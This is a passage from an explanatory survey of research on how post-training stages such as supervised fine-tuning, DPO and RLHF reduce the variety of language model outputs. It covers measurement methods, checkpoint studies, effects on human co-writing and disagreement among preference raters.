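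Some finished models show odds as extreme as those in the calculation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports on prompts that ask a model to pick among options with equal probability. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and in some cases the odds in its favour were above 1.2 million to one. The study attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result cannot be attributed to the reward stage alone.

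The last objection, which Slocum and colleagues raise even though they want more variety, is that some of the lost variety was error. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random noise. If joke A is better and the 25% of judges who chose B were careless, a policy that copies the judges' shares tells the worse joke a quarter of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds for A are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, so sharpening acts like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues' method worked best at a setting between ordinary training and exact proportionality, and they suggest noise as one reason.

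For some prompts, the lost variety was not worth having, but we can't tell from the votes which prompts those are. Judges might split 75 to 25 between two jokes because some made a mistake, because some have a different sense of humour, or because some liked both jokes equally and picked at random. The policy drops the minority's choice in every case, which is the right response to carelessness but the wrong one to a difference in taste.

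### Whether one number is at fault

Giving each response a single number as its reward can in principle produce any spread of answers that the reference model can give. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a construction that sets each response's reward to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its desired probability to its probability under the reference model. The optimal policy then has exactly the desired probabilities. Turning a 90/10 split into 50/50 at $\beta = 0.1$ takes an extra reward of $0.1 \ln 9$, about 0.22, for the rarer joke. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, adds a bonus of this kind to good responses. The answers therefore narrow because the number is fitted to preferences alone and then maximised with a small penalty and with updates that favour whatever is common, not because there is only one number.

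Changing the optimisation still leaves a problem, because the corrected reward depends on things that no judge was asked about. The bonus for the rarer joke reflects how rarely the model produces it, not how funny it is. The model's probabilities show how rare each response is, but they don't show which responses are versions of the same joke. If a model can word one pun in a thousand ways and another in ten, making all 1,010 wordings equally likely means that it produces the first pun 99% of the time.

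Sinha and colleagues could divide rewards by frequency because their tasks had a rule for deciding when two outcomes were the same. Similarly, d'Aliberti and colleagues built their benchmark from puzzles so that a program could both check a solution and identify which solution it was. Jokes, stories and pictures have no such program. For them, better optimisation can stop training from exaggerating small preferences, but keeping several kinds of good answer also requires information about which answers are alike, which comparisons of quality do not contain.

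## Measuring lost variety and finding where training lost it

The theory predicts that training on one reward will narrow a model's answers, but researchers need measurements to find out how much and at which stage of training. In the usual experiment, they sample K responses to each prompt in a fixed list, score how much those responses differ from one another, and average the scores over the prompts. They repeat this for each saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from the base model to the finished assistant. The change in score between two successive checkpoints shows how much variety the training between them removed or added.

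Scores also depend on the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the model draws each token with the probability it has computed. A temperature of $t$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/t$, so at 0.6, odds of 9 to 1 become about 39 to 1. A model therefore looks less varied at a low temperature, and scores are comparable only when K and the temperature are the same.

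### Scoring a set of answers

The simplest scores count wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and responses that keep repeating the same phrases contain few different n-grams. Longer responses repeat more by chance, so many studies correct for length by using expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{N}\right)}$$

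Here $U$ is the number of different n-grams in the set, $N$ is the total number of n-grams, and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in $N$ random draws from $V$ possibilities.

Scores for variety in meaning use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Researchers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of responses.

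Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" with "Time is a river that carries us along", "The hours flow like a stream, sweeping everyone downstream" and "Our days drift past on an unstoppable current". A second model answers "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver". The table assumes a cosine similarity of 0.9 between any two of the first model's answers and 0.7 between any two of the second model's answers.

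| Score | One idea, three wordings | Three ideas, one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 24 of 25 | 6 of 12 |
| Different two-word runs | 22 of 22 | 5 of 9 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vendi score | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The Vendi score in the last row turns the cosines into an effective number of different responses. The cosines form a square table with one row and one column per response. Dividing every entry by K gives a table whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and the score is $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i)$. It equals 1 when all responses are identical and K when every cosine between two responses is zero. Answers to the same prompt always have something in common, so the score is usually far below the number of ideas. For example, sixteen responses with a cosine of 0.7 between every pair score only 3.9. The Vendi score uses the same cosines as the mean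 distance, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

Embeddings can also miss disagreement. Two answers about whether a city should ban cars may use much the same words but reach opposite conclusions. To detect this, researchers use a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), which estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another. For each pair of responses, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. The NLI score is 1 minus the average of these differences. It is near 0 when the responses imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

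A more direct approach is to group responses that have the same meaning and count the groups. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten responses to each of a set of real user requests, using the grouping method of NoveltyBench, a benchmark based on human labels of equivalence. The base model Llama-3-8B gave an average of 8.13 different answers per request, and the version trained as an assistant gave 2.58. The average quality score from a reward model rose from 1.28 to 7.62. This comparison gives an idea of how much variety is lost between a base model and an assistant, but it doesn't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from that of preference training.

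### Preference training compared with imitation

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of these stages. They trained LLaMA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and trained the policy against it using PPO with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 before the reinforcement learning and 16 after it.

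After RLHF, the 16 summaries of a post were much more alike in their n-grams and embeddings, but their NLI score did not differ meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues also scored a set of one summary from each of the 500 posts, to test whether the model used a single style whatever the input. RLHF reduced variety across posts too, but only slightly.

They also tested whether the reward model's scores alone could explain that uniform style. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The chosen summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both n-grams and embeddings. Selecting by reward did not produce the uniform style, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed to it.

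Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made them less varied. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a larger $\beta$ should increase variety by keeping the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Training most likely did not reach the optimum, so developers cannot count on the penalty to preserve variety.

In initial experiments with models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because the scores were designed for texts of about a sentence, and these responses were much longer. The result is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserved variety. They also measured only from the SFT model onwards, which leaves out any variety that SFT itself had removed from the base model.

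### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) starts from the base model and uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release the training data and a checkpoint after every stage. The study covers 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions of value. Each model wrote 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6, and there were usually 500 prompts per task. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, but the scores cover only the final answers.

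The checkpoints belong to three lines of training. Think models are trained to reason step by step, and Instruct models to answer directly. Both go through SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

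| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow source, since a model that imitates two similar models learns to answer like them.

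The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had kept 38% of the base model's variety. Further training on examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, raised this to 62%. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. The wider range of examples is the likely reason for the increase, although retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own.

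DPO had a larger effect in the Instruct line than the percentages suggest, because it removed 23 of the 62 points that were left, or 37% of the remaining variety. In the Think line, it removed 4 of 38 points, about 11%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied each model's answers were before DPO. If a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the chosen and rejected responses both resemble that answer, and DPO has little left to suppress. But the two lines also used different preference pairs, so the data may account for some of the difference.

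The 93% for RL-Zero does not show that preference training is harmless, because all of these models trained on verifiable rewards. On stories, a language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero's output to the base model's only about half the time. The rewards had nothing to do with storytelling, and the models kept writing much as the base model did. A reward model fitted to preferences would have shaped the stories directly. RL-Zero also improved less than the finished Think model where its rewards did apply. Its models solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in the test set GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

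Verifiable rewards can also narrow answers considerably. On GSM8K, the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety, more than any other stage after SFT in either line. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for writing working code kept 88%.

The stories show the same pattern as the river metaphors. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The finished model uses more varied language to tell more similar stories, so anyone relying on the n-gram score alone would conclude that training had made the stories more varied. The n-gram score also falls when a single response repeats itself, so part of its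 rise may only reflect repetition within the base model's responses. The NLI score hardly moved, from 1.16 to 1.12, so the stories did not come to imply one another.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the sameness. They made the Think models skip the reasoning and concluded that this recovered no variety on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the mean distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But much of the recovered variety may have come from bad summaries, because the share that a judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38% to 13%.

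### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Mistakes raise all of these scores. If a model solves a problem correctly in eight of 16 responses and goes wrong in a different way in each of the others, it will look varied, and training that removes the mistakes will look like a loss of variety. To tell the two apart, Karouzos and colleagues took the six tasks with checkable answers and computed the mean embedding distance twice, first over all 16 responses and then over only the correct ones. If only the first distance falls, training has removed mistakes, but if both fall, the correct answers have become more alike.

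On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the distance among all responses fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the finished Instruct model. Among correct programs, it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, a tenth as much, so nearly all the lost variety came from incorrect responses. But the base model solved only 14% of the problems even with 16 attempts, so this result is based on at most 23 problems where its correct programs can be compared with one another.

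The share of the lost variety that persists among correct answers differs widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues put it at under 10% on HumanEval, 38% on another programming set, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions about its form, such as a word limit, and accepts any content. It is the closest of the six tasks to an open request, and it has the largest share. Stories and contested questions have no list of correct answers, so this method cannot separate the loss among correct answers from the rest.

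Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, extend the idea to stories by having a language model judge quality. For two responses $a$ and $b$, they multiply the quality of each, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much the two differ:

$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

Two bad stories add almost nothing to the average over pairs, however different they are. For programs, quality means running without an error, and two programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. The tasks specify only the kind of input, so a program may compute anything from it.

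By this standard, preference-trained models produced more variety than SFT or base models, in both programs and stories. Shypula and colleagues found that, among the programs that ran, those from preference-trained models were more alike. But so many more of them ran that their total variety was still higher. This is the strongest evidence against the view that preference training simply destroys variety, because the standard counts what a user could use.

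The scoring weakens the result for programs because the pairwise rule, as Shypula and colleagues write it, counts two programs as different when one runs and the other crashes. A model whose programs run half the time would score about 0.5 even if all its working programs did the same thing. The formula for stories avoids this problem because a quality of zero makes the whole product zero.

Whether the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety also depends on how many responses the user samples. Suppose a base model writes 16 jokes, including four good ones that are all different, while a trained model writes 16 good jokes of six kinds. The trained model offers more good jokes and more kinds of them. But if the user samples 160 jokes from each and throws away the bad ones, the base model may provide 40 different good jokes, while the trained model may still provide only six kinds.

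Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured such a reversal in mathematics. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on verifiable rewards, without using preferences, for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The extra training barely helped someone who asks once, and it made the model worse for someone who asks many times and can recognise a correct answer.

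### Likeness between models

Sampling from several models instead of one may recover little variety, because different models often give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models and describe 25 of them in detail. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the same line word for word.

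These figures describe finished models, so they do not show which stage of training made them alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text written by other models, but they do not determine the causes.

A cosine of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give that range only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in the original responses. They grouped the answers to each request by idea and computed the cosine between answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model did the grouping and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs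 in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an excess remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Counting ideas directly gives a clearer result for at least one prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. It was a river in 90% of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, and in 81% of 750 responses from 15 newer ones. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures are close to the worst case.

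Nobody knows how often people would compare time to a river if asked for a metaphor about time. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might well repeat it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that most of their paid participants' answers came from language models and did not use them.

### Too much variety as well as too little

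Where human answers exist, they provide a target for how varied a model's answers should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If 75% of people give answer A and 25% give answer B, this probability is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. For a model that gives A 99% of the time, it is 0.98, which is 1.57 times the human figure. For a model that gives each answer half the time, it is 0.5, which is 0.8 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied.

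Skobelev and colleagues tested four models already trained as assistants. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored the similarity of programs instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' programs varied more than people's did. Some of that extra variety may again be error, since the human programs were all accepted solutions and the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

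Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on human answers. With enough examples, the ratios on all three surveys came close to 1, and the ratios for programs moved towards 1 from above and below. They also prove that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A model that imitates its examples closely enough must therefore reproduce their variety. This fits the results for Olmo 3, where imitating two teachers removed variety and adding more sources brought some of it back. The loss at SFT comes at least partly from the choice of examples, which developers can change.

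### What a user can still ask for

All the studies so far sample responses to a plain request. A model might tell the same kind of joke every time by default but produce any other kind when asked, in which case much of the loss would be easy to undo. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures both default collapse, which is the narrowing of a model's answers to a neutral prompt, and steerability, which is the model's ability to take a requested view.

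Their questions describe everyday decisions on which people with different cultural values disagree, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. They trained models to favour one side of each of six such disagreements, and further copies to favour the other side. They used SFT on three models, RLHF on one of them and DPO on another. At each checkpoint, they asked new questions, first without saying which side to take and then with an instruction to take one side. They counted a model as steerable on a question only if it took each side when instructed to.

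Under SFT, the models chose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability also fell under all three training methods, including on topics the training had not covered. In RLHF and DPO, it fell further with a weaker KL penalty. Models that stopped following instructions on multiple-choice questions chose the favoured side whichever side they were told to take. Free-form answers stayed steerable for longer, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

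In most of these failures, the models could no longer tell which answer expressed the requested view. In a small share, they recognised the right answer but did not give it. Further training only in recognising the views restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly in place. This suggests that a model can have a narrow default and still express other views when asked, if developers train for both.

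Dierking and colleagues show that asking for something different may not always recover what a model's default responses have lost. The damage also appeared under SFT, so it does not depend on preference optimisation. They made their training one-sided on purpose and do not present it as a measurement of commercial assistants, whose training mixes many aims.

### How much is due to preference optimisation

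In the Olmo 3 study, DPO accounted for about a third of the points lost in the Instruct line (23 of 66), but only about 6% in the Think line (4 of the 66 lost before reinforcement learning restored 4). These shares depend on the order of the stages, because each stage can only remove what the earlier ones have left. DPO might have removed far more if it had come straight after the base model.

These shares also may not carry over to RLHF in its original form. Karouzos and colleagues studied DPO on pairs partly judged by a GPT model, followed by training on rewards from automatic checks. No stage fitted a reward model to people's comparisons and trained the policy against it. The summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues come closest to that, using human-written examples and human comparisons throughout, and their reinforcement learning stage clearly reduced variety. It is unknown how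 large that loss is compared with the loss from the base model to SFT.

Preferences may also account for some of the variety lost at SFT. SFT trained the Olmo 3 models to imitate text from models that had already been through their own reward-based training. For DeepSeek R1, that training included rewards for general preferences. Some of the 62% may therefore be narrowing that the Olmo 3 models picked up from an earlier model's answers, but no study has measured how much.

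Preference optimisation is thus one cause of lost variety, but not the only one. In the one study that follows a model from the base onwards, SFT removed more variety than preference optimisation did in both lines. Ding and colleagues' proposal cannot bring back answers that a model stopped giving before the search began, so its success also depends on how varied the starting model's answers are.

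## Deciding which variety to keep

If a model used to give three different dates for Einstein's birth and now always gives the right one, losing that variety does no harm. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that researchers should decide what ought to vary in each kind of task before they measure variety. They call two responses to a prompt functionally different if a user would see a meaningful difference between them, and they sort prompts into eight categories by what counts as a meaningful difference.

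### Four prompts

The table applies this idea to four requests. The last two are tasks from an experiment in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026).

| Prompt | What must stay the same | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| When was Albert Einstein born? | The date | Only the wording |
| Prove that there are infinitely many primes | The conclusion, and the soundness of each step | The strategy |
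| Write a story of three to five sentences using "stamp", "letter" and "send" | The length and the three words | Plot, character and style |
| The stars are disappearing one by one. What could explain it? | The event to be explained | The ideas |

Varying the wording of the date of birth is harmless but adds little. For the proof, a second strategy is worth having. Euclid multiplied the primes in any finite list and added one, which gives a number with a prime factor outside the list. Euler showed that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes grows without limit. A student who is lost in one proof may follow the other, and the two techniques are useful for different further problems. Changing the letters in Euclid's proof does not produce a second strategy, although a score that counts n-grams would register a difference.

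In the brainstorm, only the ideas matter. Among the answers Nguyen and colleagues print, people working alone suggested that an artist was erasing the stars from an illusion, that a huge cloud was drifting past, and that aliens were draining the stars' energy. A Qwen3 model suggested three nearly identical ideas: a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

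To check that their categories match what people notice, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Half used their own sense of a meaningful difference, and the other half saw the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Language models given the definitions correlated with the unguided group at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. On questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43. The study had only five prompts per category and left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them, so the row for proofs is supported only by argument.

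### One success in many tries, or success every time

The main technical reason to want variety is that it helps with repeated attempts at hard problems. If a program can check each attempt, a single correct one is enough. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer needs reliability, which is measured by pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts are correct.

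The same answers can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose a model answers a question six times and is right five times. Any four of those answers include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and only five of them contain no wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used both measures on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on all sixteen tries, four at each variant, their average fell to 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen. At least one model had got each question wrong while the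 test was being written, so these are not error rates for everyday requests. But the results show how quickly small error rates add up for a business that sends a model the same kind of question all day.

This is a strong argument for consistent answers, which many products need. Two customers who ask about the same refund policy should hear the same thing. The argument is weaker for narrowing a model's output in general. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half to questions it got right only sometimes. Making a model always give its most common answer would help with some of the second half but none of the first, and the model would be wrong every time on questions where its most common answer is wrong. A model can also be dependable while varying its method, since one that proves the theorem in five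 different ways, all sound, scores 100% on both measures.

How much variety helps with repeated attempts depends on how hard the problems are. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 model, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The finished Think model had lost most of its variety, but this did no harm on these problems. Losing variety did hurt in the harder test by Chen and colleagues, where further training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Repeated attempts are therefore a good reason for variety when first attempts usually fail and there is a way to recognise a success. In a brainstorm, the user has to judge the suggestions, and few people will read 256 of them.

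### Tastes and depictions

A second reason for variety is that people like different things. Suppose 75% of users prefer joke A, 25% prefer joke B, and each user is satisfied only by the joke they prefer. A model that always tells A satisfies 75% of users. A model that tells each joke in proportion to its support satisfies $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%. For people who ask once, random variety does worse because many who wanted A get B. The model can satisfy everyone by telling both jokes, or by telling each user the one they prefer. Differences in taste are therefore a reason to show each person several options or adapt to the person, but not to vary a single answer at random.

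Quality can also outweigh variety for someone who wants only one answer. Karouzos and colleagues report that a language model acting as judge preferred the stories of the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the finished models' stories were much more alike.

The third reason is fairness in what a model depicts, and here random variation does help. A single picture of a doctor as a man is not misleading, but a model that draws a man every time misrepresents doctors. The whole set of pictures can become fairer even if no single user sees the range. The pictures have to vary in the right respect, though, because a model could raise its embedding score by changing the room, lighting and camera angle while still drawing only men. Some pictures also have to match the facts. A portrait of Einstein should be as accurate as his date of birth,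 and Jain and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong notion of variety for a factual question could misrepresent history.

### What people write with AI help

The fourth reason is that people's own writing may grow alike if many of them use the same assistant, even though each writer is satisfied. The early experiments found this effect. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to write 300 short essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT. When using a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

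Essays written with InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, made slightly more similar points than essays written alone, with an average overlap of 0.166 against 0.154. Essays written with GPT-3, which was not trained this way, had an average overlap of 0.158, not significantly different from writing alone. The sentences that people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written alone, so the similarity came from the text that InstructGPT contributed. The two models also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that the preference stage caused the effect.

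Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers who did not know which stories had involved AI rated those in the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than the unaided ones. Writers who scored as least creative on a word-association test gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the assistant, but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

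*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, also found that people produce less diverse ideas when they work with AI. Across six results with 1,017 participants, the pooled reduction in diversity was 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlier.

Later experiments tried to find out which kind of AI help reduces variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. The metaphors became more alike when GPT-4o suggested them, but stayed about as varied as those written without AI when people thought of their own and GPT-4o suggested only the sentence explaining it. Suggested metaphors also raised the average ratings for aptness and explanation, so individual writers again had a reason to choose the kind of help that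 made the metaphors more alike.

Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their experiment, more variety remained when the model supplied the ideas and people wrote the text than when the roles were swapped. For the vanishing stars and similar puzzles, people who started from the model's ideas produced a slightly wider range than people working alone.

Part of the conflict probably comes from what each team measured. Dong and Yakura's main score covered only the metaphor, which is the idea in a few words. Nguyen and colleagues scored the whole text, including the writer's wording and details. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in their score, the texts with AI-written explanations were also more alike than the unaided ones, and no longer differed significantly from those with AI-supplied metaphors. An assistant seems to narrow whichever part of the work it does. That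 does not explain why the model's ideas widened the range of hypotheses. People may have treated those ideas as starting points when they had to write the answer themselves.

The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people use the assistant. If a share $x$ of writers use it, two texts picked at random are both unaided, both assisted, or one of each. Nguyen and colleagues write the average difference between them as

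$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{HH} + 2x(1-x)\, D_{HA} + x^2 D_{AA}$$

where $D_{HH}$ is the average difference between two unaided texts, $D_{AA}$ between two assisted texts, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each. Take $D_{HH} = 0.6$, $D_{HA} = 0.7$ and $D_{AA} = 0.3$ as an illustration. With nobody using the assistant, variety is 0.6. When a fifth of writers use it, variety rises to 0.62, because assisted texts are unlike the unaided ones. When everyone uses it, variety falls to 0.3. An assistant can thus add to the range of what people write while it is new and shrink it once it is common. Nguyen and colleagues saw several such peaks when the assistant drew on five models and a range of personas, which also kept variety higher in most settings. They calculated these curves by mixing texts from separate groups, and did not observe people taking up the assistant.

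Writers can undo some of the narrowing. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran randomised trials with 200 story writers and 400 writers of product pitches, and let those with AI access chat freely with the assistant. Most asked for a complete draft. These first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding scores, than the texts people submitted. The submitted texts were still more alike than unaided ones on most of these scores. A bonus for originality made the assisted pitches more varied, though still less varied than unaided ones, and had no significant effect on the stories.

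### Variety on request

A model could give one dependable answer by default and several different ones when a user asks. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a model trained to work in both ways, and uses Einstein's birthday as its example of a question that needs no variety. This approach answers most of the objections to variety. It also suits differences in taste, since users who want a choice can get one. But it assumes that the model can still produce the alternatives, which experiments by Dierking and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

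Letting users ask for several outputs helps less when the reasons for variety concern many users at once. Someone who wants one picture of a doctor has no reason to ask for ten, so whether the pictures are fair across all users depends on the default. The default also determines how varied the ideas are when a thousand people each ask for one story idea. Even if they all ask for five, they may get the same five. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could request up to five ideas asked for 2.55 on average, and their stories were still more alike than those of unaided writers.

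People may also not notice that they need alternatives. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people with an AI writing assistant shift from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's suggestions. A writer who never formed their own idea has nothing to compare a suggestion with. Putting more effort into prompts may not help much either. In the story trial, Jo and Raghavan found that people offered a bonus for originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts than those offered a bonus for quality, without a matching gain in variety. Much of the variety that writers recovered seems to have come from their own editing.

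A request for variety also has to specify the kind of variety. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt. When given general instructions to be different, models gave about two different answers, on average, to questions with only one correct answer, and failed to produce different strategies for mathematical problems. When the instructions named the kind of difference that suited the task, GPT-4o gave a single answer to the factual questions and two or three strategies for the mathematical ones. This requires the model to recognise the kind of task, which the commercial models in the study did for about 85% of prompts and the open ones for only about half.

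Naming the kind of difference is harder for stories. A model can be instructed to change the plot, the tone or the point of view, but that doesn't determine whether the result is a new story or the old one retold. The annotators also agreed least on creative writing, where their labels matched 74% of the time, compared with 99% for questions with one correct answer.

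## Dealing with judges who disagree

Recruiting a wider range of judges can make the judgements fairer and more accurate without making the model's answers more varied. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue for such recruiting because people's social position affects what they notice, and the blind spots in one view often show up only by contrast with another. But if developers average the votes of a thousand people from fifty countries into one reward, the model may still tell everyone the same joke. Conversely, a model could please a single judge with puns, satire and slapstick if that judge enjoys all three equally.

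### What a split vote can mean

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Judges disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to taste or unclear requests. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. This is evidence against treating split votes as carelessness, although the researchers inferred the causes without asking the judges and agreed only moderately with one another about them.

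An even split between judges can have several causes. Suppose 100 people compare joke A with joke B and the vote is 50 to 50. Each judge's preference may change from day to day. Half of them may always prefer A and the other half B. Or they may all find the jokes equally good and pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties.

| Behind the 50/50 vote | Two judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees | Would answer "neither" |
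|---|---|---|---|
| Passing preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

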